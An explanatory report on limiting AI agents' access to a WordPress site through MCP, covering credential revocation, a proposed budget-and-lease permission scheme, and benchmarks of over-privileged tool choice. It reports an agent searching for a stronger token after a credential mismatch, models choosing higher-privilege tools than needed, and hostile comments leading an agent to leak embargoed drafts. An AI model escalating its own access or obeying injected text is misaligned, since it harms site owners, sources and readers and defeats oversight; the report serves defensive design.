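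The MCP server could close the gap by keeping its own list of withdrawn grants and checking every call against it, in addition to looking up each token. The example site's agent makes about 190 calls a day, including reads, so the extra work is negligible. If the server caches each result for 30 seconds to save lookups, a withdrawn grant could keep working for up to 30 seconds. If the lookup fails, the server should refuse live writes, because otherwise a network fault would restore the agent's access.

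The other remedy is to shorten the token's lifetime. With five-minute tokens, the agent would lose access within five minutes even without a lookup, but it would need 12 renewals an hour. Neither method stops a call that the content system is already carrying out.

### Credentials outside the consent flow

Withdrawing OAuth consent doesn't end an agent's access if its credential doesn't depend on that consent. Some tools are designed to use such credentials. For example, AcrossAI, a WordPress plug-in that manages MCP connections, generates remote configurations that use Application Passwords and turn off the search for an OAuth server. An agent connected this way has no refresh token to revoke.

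Application Passwords also don't expire. In *Invalidate application password*, a feature request awaiting review, the WordPress user senna765 complains that a password with no expiry date can end up in server logs. WordPress can send a new password to the application in a web address, and web servers commonly log the addresses they receive. When the feature arrived in 2020, WordPress expected future versions to limit what each password could do, for example to managing content (*Application Passwords: Integration Guide*). Its current documentation, *Application Passwords*, describes neither such limits nor an expiry date.

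It does describe how to revoke a single password, either in the user's profile or from the command line. If the agent's account is number 7, an administrator could run:

```bash
wp user application-password list 7 --fields=uuid,name,created,last_used,last_ip
wp user application-password delete 7 <uuid>
```

A password's "last used" time is accurate only to within 24 hours, according to the launch guide, so it can help find abandoned passwords but can't show whether the agent used one earlier the same day. Hostinger, a web host, advises users to create a separate password for each tool, so that revoking one doesn't disconnect the others. In an emergency, one line of code can disable the whole feature, but this also disables passwords that people still need.

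MemberPress also limits the harm by making every Application Password connection read-only, whatever the user's role. This restriction may not apply to WordPress's ordinary web API, so a leaked password still needs revoking.

Deleting a key from a configuration file is not the same as revoking it. A local MCP server that read the key at startup can go on using it, and copies may survive in backups or in unrelated files, like the one where the agent found PocketOS's token. Connected services can hold copies too. If an editor disconnects the chat application from an integration platform, the platform may keep its own password for the website. The reliable method is to revoke each credential at the system that accepts it:

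| Credential | Does it end by itself? | Where to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Yes, after its set lifetime | Authorization server, if the MCP server checks there |
| Refresh token | Depends on the authorization server | Authorization server |
| MCP server's own credential | Depends on the content system | Content system |
| Application Password | No | User's profile in WordPress |
| API key in a configuration file | Often not | Service that issued the key |
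| Copy held by a connected service | Only when the original does | Wherever the original came from |

### Elastic least privilege

Revocation depends on someone noticing a problem or remembering that a key exists. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (October 2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a system that revokes permissions automatically, but they do not test it experimentally.

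The agent starts with a few permissions and pays for any others by the minute. A program outside the model, the issuer, sets the price, grants each permission as a lease and withdraws it at the end. The example site could use these settings, with budget and lease figures from the paper's own illustration:

| Part | Meaning | Setting on the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always holds, free of charge | Read published posts |
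| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Also read comments and drafts, and make its five usual kinds of write |
| Ceiling | What it may never hold at any price | Administrative writes; comments, embargoed drafts and live writes in one session |
| Lease | The longest that one grant can last | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | What pays for everything above the baseline | Up to 600 units, with 5 more each minute |

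The forbidden combination comes from Meta's Rule of Two. The price depends on how powerful the agent's extra permissions are and how close the session is to that combination:

```text
cost per minute = s × (sum of the weights above the baseline)

weights: read 1, write 3, administer 9
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
φ = share of the forbidden combination already present
```

With one of the three elements present, φ is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, *s* is 3. All three would make the price infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before calculating it.

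Suppose the agent has to check readers' comments and correct page 12:

| Step | Weight held | Elements present | *s* | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | None | 1 | 0 |
| Read comments for 4 minutes | 1 | Comments | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Also hold permission to edit page 12, for 1 minute | 1 + 3 | Comments, live writes | 3 | 12 |
| Give up the comments, keep page 12 for 2 minutes | 3 | Comments, live writes | 3 | 9 |
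| Give up page 12 | 0 | Comments, live writes | 3 | 0 |
| Ask for an embargoed draft | Refused | All three | None | None |

The job uses 36 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240. The comments still count after the agent gives up access to them, because it has already read them. If it had never opened them, permission to edit page 12 would have used 4.5 units a minute instead of 9.

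These figures leave out a surcharge for repeated requests, which fades with time. The surcharge makes a burst of requests use up more of the budget, whether the burst comes from an attack or an agent stuck in a loop. If the agent needs something within the envelope that its budget can't cover, the issuer asks the owner to approve it and adds later requests to the same question. One question about 22 permissions should cause less approval fatigue than 22 prompts.

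Unlike an ordinary budget, the scheme shows the agent's planner, the component that chooses its actions, how much more of the budget each possible tool would use per minute before the agent requests it. It also shows how much of the budget unused permissions are taking up, and gives the planner a way to release them and a reason for every refusal. An agent trying to finish its task then has an incentive to give permissions back, which MCP's scopes don't provide.

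It is unknown whether a planner would act on the prices. Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation to illustrate the model, and they warn against treating it as an empirical result. They suggest comparing agents under four conditions: no signal, an instruction to prefer fewer permissions, prices without enforcement, and prices with an enforced budget. Even if the prices had no effect, the issuer would still enforce the ceiling, the leases and the budget, since these don't depend on how the planner behaves.

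The enforcement covers only permissions that pass through the issuer, so neither the budget nor the ceiling would apply to a forgotten Application Password. It also depends on someone labeling every tool correctly. If `set_image_description` isn't labeled as a live write, the agent could obtain the forbidden combination through it.

Even when everything works, the budget limits how long an agent can hold permissions but does little to limit the harm it can do with them. If an agent that has read hostile comments holds all five write permissions, it uses 45 units a minute before any surcharge. A full budget therefore lasts 15 minutes, while a leak takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding actions that nobody can undo, or asking for approval each time. The weights don't distinguish these actions from reversible ones, since deleting a tag has the same weight as saving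 a draft.

They concede several other weaknesses. The amount of budget each action uses is arbitrary, and an owner can make the agent useless by setting the budget too low or remove the resistance by setting it too high. A hostile comment could lead the agent to waste its budget and block legitimate work. The amounts may also reveal secrets, because an embargoed draft that uses more of the budget to open than an ordinary one stands out as worth stealing.

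Over many tasks, the system would propose adding frequently leased permissions to the baseline. On the example site, the obvious candidate is permission to edit image descriptions, which account for 100 of the 120 weekly writes. But every session would then begin with a live write available, and the ceiling would stop any session from reading both comments and embargoed drafts. The owner would have to decide whether the convenience is worth these drawbacks.

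### What the agent has already read

Suppose the agent opens an embargoed draft at 10:00 and an editor withdraws `drafts:read` at 10:05. The agent can't open another draft, but the first one is still in the conversation, which the host resends to the model with later requests. If the agent can still change image descriptions, it can put a sentence from the draft on a public page.

Parkinson and colleagues make the ceiling on a session's access depend on the access it has held before as well as the access it holds now. In their simulated attack, an agent follows a hostile instruction and reads private software projects until its budget runs out and the issuer withdraws its access. Fifteen minutes later, the agent asks to write to a public project. The issuer refuses because the session may still contain private code.

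The restriction can also block legitimate work. An agent that has read comments and an embargoed draft can't publish an approved post in the same session. A new session helps only if the agent doesn't read both again. Otherwise, the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted step has to remove the private material before handing the work over.

A new session must also start without the old conversation, any notes the host saved, or cached copies. If the agent has already passed the text to another service or an unrelated agent, the issuer can't control those copies. Editors who want to keep the old conversation as evidence should export it to a place the agent can't read before deleting it from the chat application.

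## Why agents are given more access than they need

Agents often start with more access than their tasks need. Users and developers both contribute to this, and some agents make it worse by choosing a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

### Users and the read-only switch

About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server turn on its read-only mode, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. The post gives no date or method for this figure, and doesn't specify whether a "user" is a person, an account or an installation. GitHub recommends the mode for safe exploration, but it is off by default.

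The figure shows only that 83% of users leave one simple safeguard off, not that they are careless. Many of them presumably need to write. If half of all users never write, and only they turn the mode on, about a third of those who could use it without losing anything have done so. If only a fifth never write, 85% of them have. Some users may also have limited their agents in another way. GitHub (2026) announced in January that the server now filters its tools by the token's permissions, so a read-only token should remove the writing tools without any further setting. Conversely, someone in read-only mode may still have a powerful token on disk.

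Choosing a narrow token takes more thought than choosing a broad one. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user logs in to GitHub with an older type of token that covers every repository the user can access. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two reading tools, and a token that could only read that repository would be enough. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing, and the one after that might involve another repository. A broad token lets the user set up access once for all of these tasks.

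People may not notice excess access because they rarely use it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. A person with an unneeded right to delete pages will probably never think of using it, but an agent might use it as soon as its usual method fails.

### Developers and defaults

A GitHub workflow is an automated job, such as running a project's tests after each change, and GitHub gives it a token for the repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could write to the repository as well as read it.

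Developers can restrict the token by adding a `permissions` field to the workflow's file. Only about 900 files had one, and 62% of those limited the job to reading. GitHub allowed writing by default at the time, so the 99.8% figure is essentially the share of files without the field. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most such jobs don't need to change code, but the figure isn't based on checking what each job needed.

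The study has other limitations. GitHub introduced the permissions setting in April 2021 (GitHub, 2021), and the researchers drew their list of repositories from activity up to July, so developers had had little time to start using it. The researchers also found the repositories through public events that workflows had caused, so the sample favours projects whose automation does write something. An owner could already make read-only the default for a whole repository, and a workflow's file doesn't show that setting. The study is therefore better evidence of how rarely developers change a default than of how much access they needed.

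GitHub (2023) called its old default for workflow permissions "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new organisations and for new repositories outside them, but did not change existing ones. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared the same 18,938 workflows at two dates. The share with no stated permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. All the projects were older than GitHub's new default, so any improvement there depended on someone changing a setting, which most had not done. Developers of MCP servers make a similar choice for their users when they decide which scopes a client requests by default.

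A broad set of tools also saves developers from predicting what users will ask for. But *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (Morrow, 2026) describes how adding the tools that users requested made their agents work worse. GitHub (2025) found that loading only 3 to 10 of the most used tools took up roughly 60% to 90% less of the model's context than the default sets.

Merging tools also shortens the list. GitHub (2025) combined several tools for reading pull requests (proposed code changes) into one called `pull_request_read`. This doesn't weaken least privilege because the combined tools only read data. But if a website developer merged `save_draft` and `publish_post` to shorten the list, the problem with `update_post` would return.

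### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent with several suitable tools may pick one with more power than the task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, health care and media. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task. Two language models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

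The agent has five turns. Its first call to each lower-privilege tool may fail with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent can then try again, switch tools or stop. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

Six of the 11 models chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

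Requests that cover many items can have the same effect. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark without attackers, found that models treat such requests as a reason to use a broad tool even when repeated calls to a narrow one would be enough. On the example site, an agent asked to describe 100 images might choose a bulk tool that can edit everything in the media library.

Yang and colleagues tested three remedies. Training models to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Instructing models to use the least privilege possible lowered the rate, but by less after tools had failed. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests. Small website owners can't retrain a commercial model, so the instruction is more practical for them.

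*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. It added a label to each tool's description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of stronger tools on every model that did this often enough to measure, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Control labels about response times did not reduce it on any model.

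But on several models, the labels mostly delayed the use of higher-privilege tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried an ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same higher-privilege tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

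The share of tasks that a model completed without any higher-privilege tool is therefore more informative. These are the results for the five larger models:

| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
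| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude scored low mostly because it was cautious. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

These results partly answer the question Parkinson and colleagues left open, since models respond to displayed costs even when nothing enforces them. The results don't give a rate for real websites, because the tools were simulated and every lower-privilege tool failed on its first call. When nothing failed, the two Qwen3 models in the rerun used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. The rates also depend on the test setup. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

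### The case for broad access

Some excess access has a purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting it to what the task needs. Tasks also change partway through. Restarting the agent with new permissions is secure, but the agent loses its context, and someone may have to explain the work again.

When an agent runs unattended overnight, a call refused for a missing permission can stop the job until an editor arrives. Policies also interrupt legitimate tasks, as PAuth did in 29 of 100.

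Refusals may even push agents to seek the broader access that the limits are meant to prevent. The errors in the 544 scenarios were temporary faults, so the studies don't show how agents react to a denied permission. But the agent at PocketOS went looking for a stronger token after a credential mismatch. A narrow grant is much less useful if the agent can find a broader credential.

Many developers of autonomous agents prefer isolation to approval prompts. They run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can work freely on a copy, and discard the copy if the agent ruins it. This makes sense for coding, where an agent may run hundreds of harmless commands and a prompt for each would waste time.

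The case for isolating the agent is weaker for a live website. Of the example site's 120 weekly writes, 108 are meant to change the real site, and the public can't read a corrected closing time that exists only in a sandbox. The agent could prepare changes on a staging copy, but a person or program must then transfer them to the live site, and that transfer needs its own permission and check. Isolation therefore suits the preparation, but the site has to limit the final write in another way.

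### Three setups of the example site

The following comparison is an analysis, not a measurement. It applies the roles, tools and weekly numbers already described to three ways of connecting the agent:

- **Open:** The agent has an Administrator's token and never asks for confirmation.
- **Prompted:** The agent has the same token, but the host shows a prompt before every write.
- **Drafting:** The agent's own account has the custom drafting role, which covers drafts and image descriptions. For anything else, the agent can only submit a proposal. The server saves it through a separate account after an editor approves it on a page that the agent can't open.

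| | Open | Prompted | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one mistaken call could reach | Any content, setting or account, including the address pattern of all 400 published posts | The same, if an editor approves the call | One draft or one image description; anything else needs approval |
| What one injected instruction could reach | A new Administrator account for a stranger, hostile code in a plug-in, every embargoed draft | The same, if an editor approves the writes; all drafts are readable without a prompt | Any draft or image description, including a leak of embargoed text; no settings, accounts or plug-ins |
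| Weekly writes that wait for a person | 0 | 120 | 8 |
| Work it blocks | None | None, but nothing can run unattended | None of the usual 120 writes; changes to settings |

The prompted setup has the same maximum damage as the open one, because a single careless approval is enough to create the stranger's account. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, but an editor with 120 requests a week has little time for each. An agent that can run commands might also bypass the host's prompts by calling WordPress's web API directly with the token. In the drafting setup, the role would still limit those calls.

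The drafting setup still contains all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The agent can read comments and embargoed drafts, and it can change public image descriptions without approval. Each description can hold 250 characters and the agent can change 30 an hour, so a hostile comment could lead it to publish 7,500 characters of private text an hour, or about 1,200 words. The standing rule that the agent can't write to the live site after reading an embargoed draft would prevent this.

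The three setups delay different work. Prompting for every write mainly slows the 100 image descriptions, which would otherwise run as a batch. The drafting setup lets those and the 12 draft edits run, and holds only the other 8 writes. An editor has to change any settings by hand, such as the opening hours in the site's footer.

At 20 seconds a prompt, the drafting setup saves about 37 minutes a week compared with the prompted one. If a developer needs 8 hours to build it, which is only a guess, the time saved makes up for the build time within about three months.

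Least-privilege access saves time over an open setup only if something goes wrong. The owner has to set up the safeguards in advance, while the accident they prevent may never happen. The people harmed by an accident may also have had no say in the agent's access, such as a reader who calls a stranger because the site lists the wrong phone number, or a source whose embargo the site breaks.
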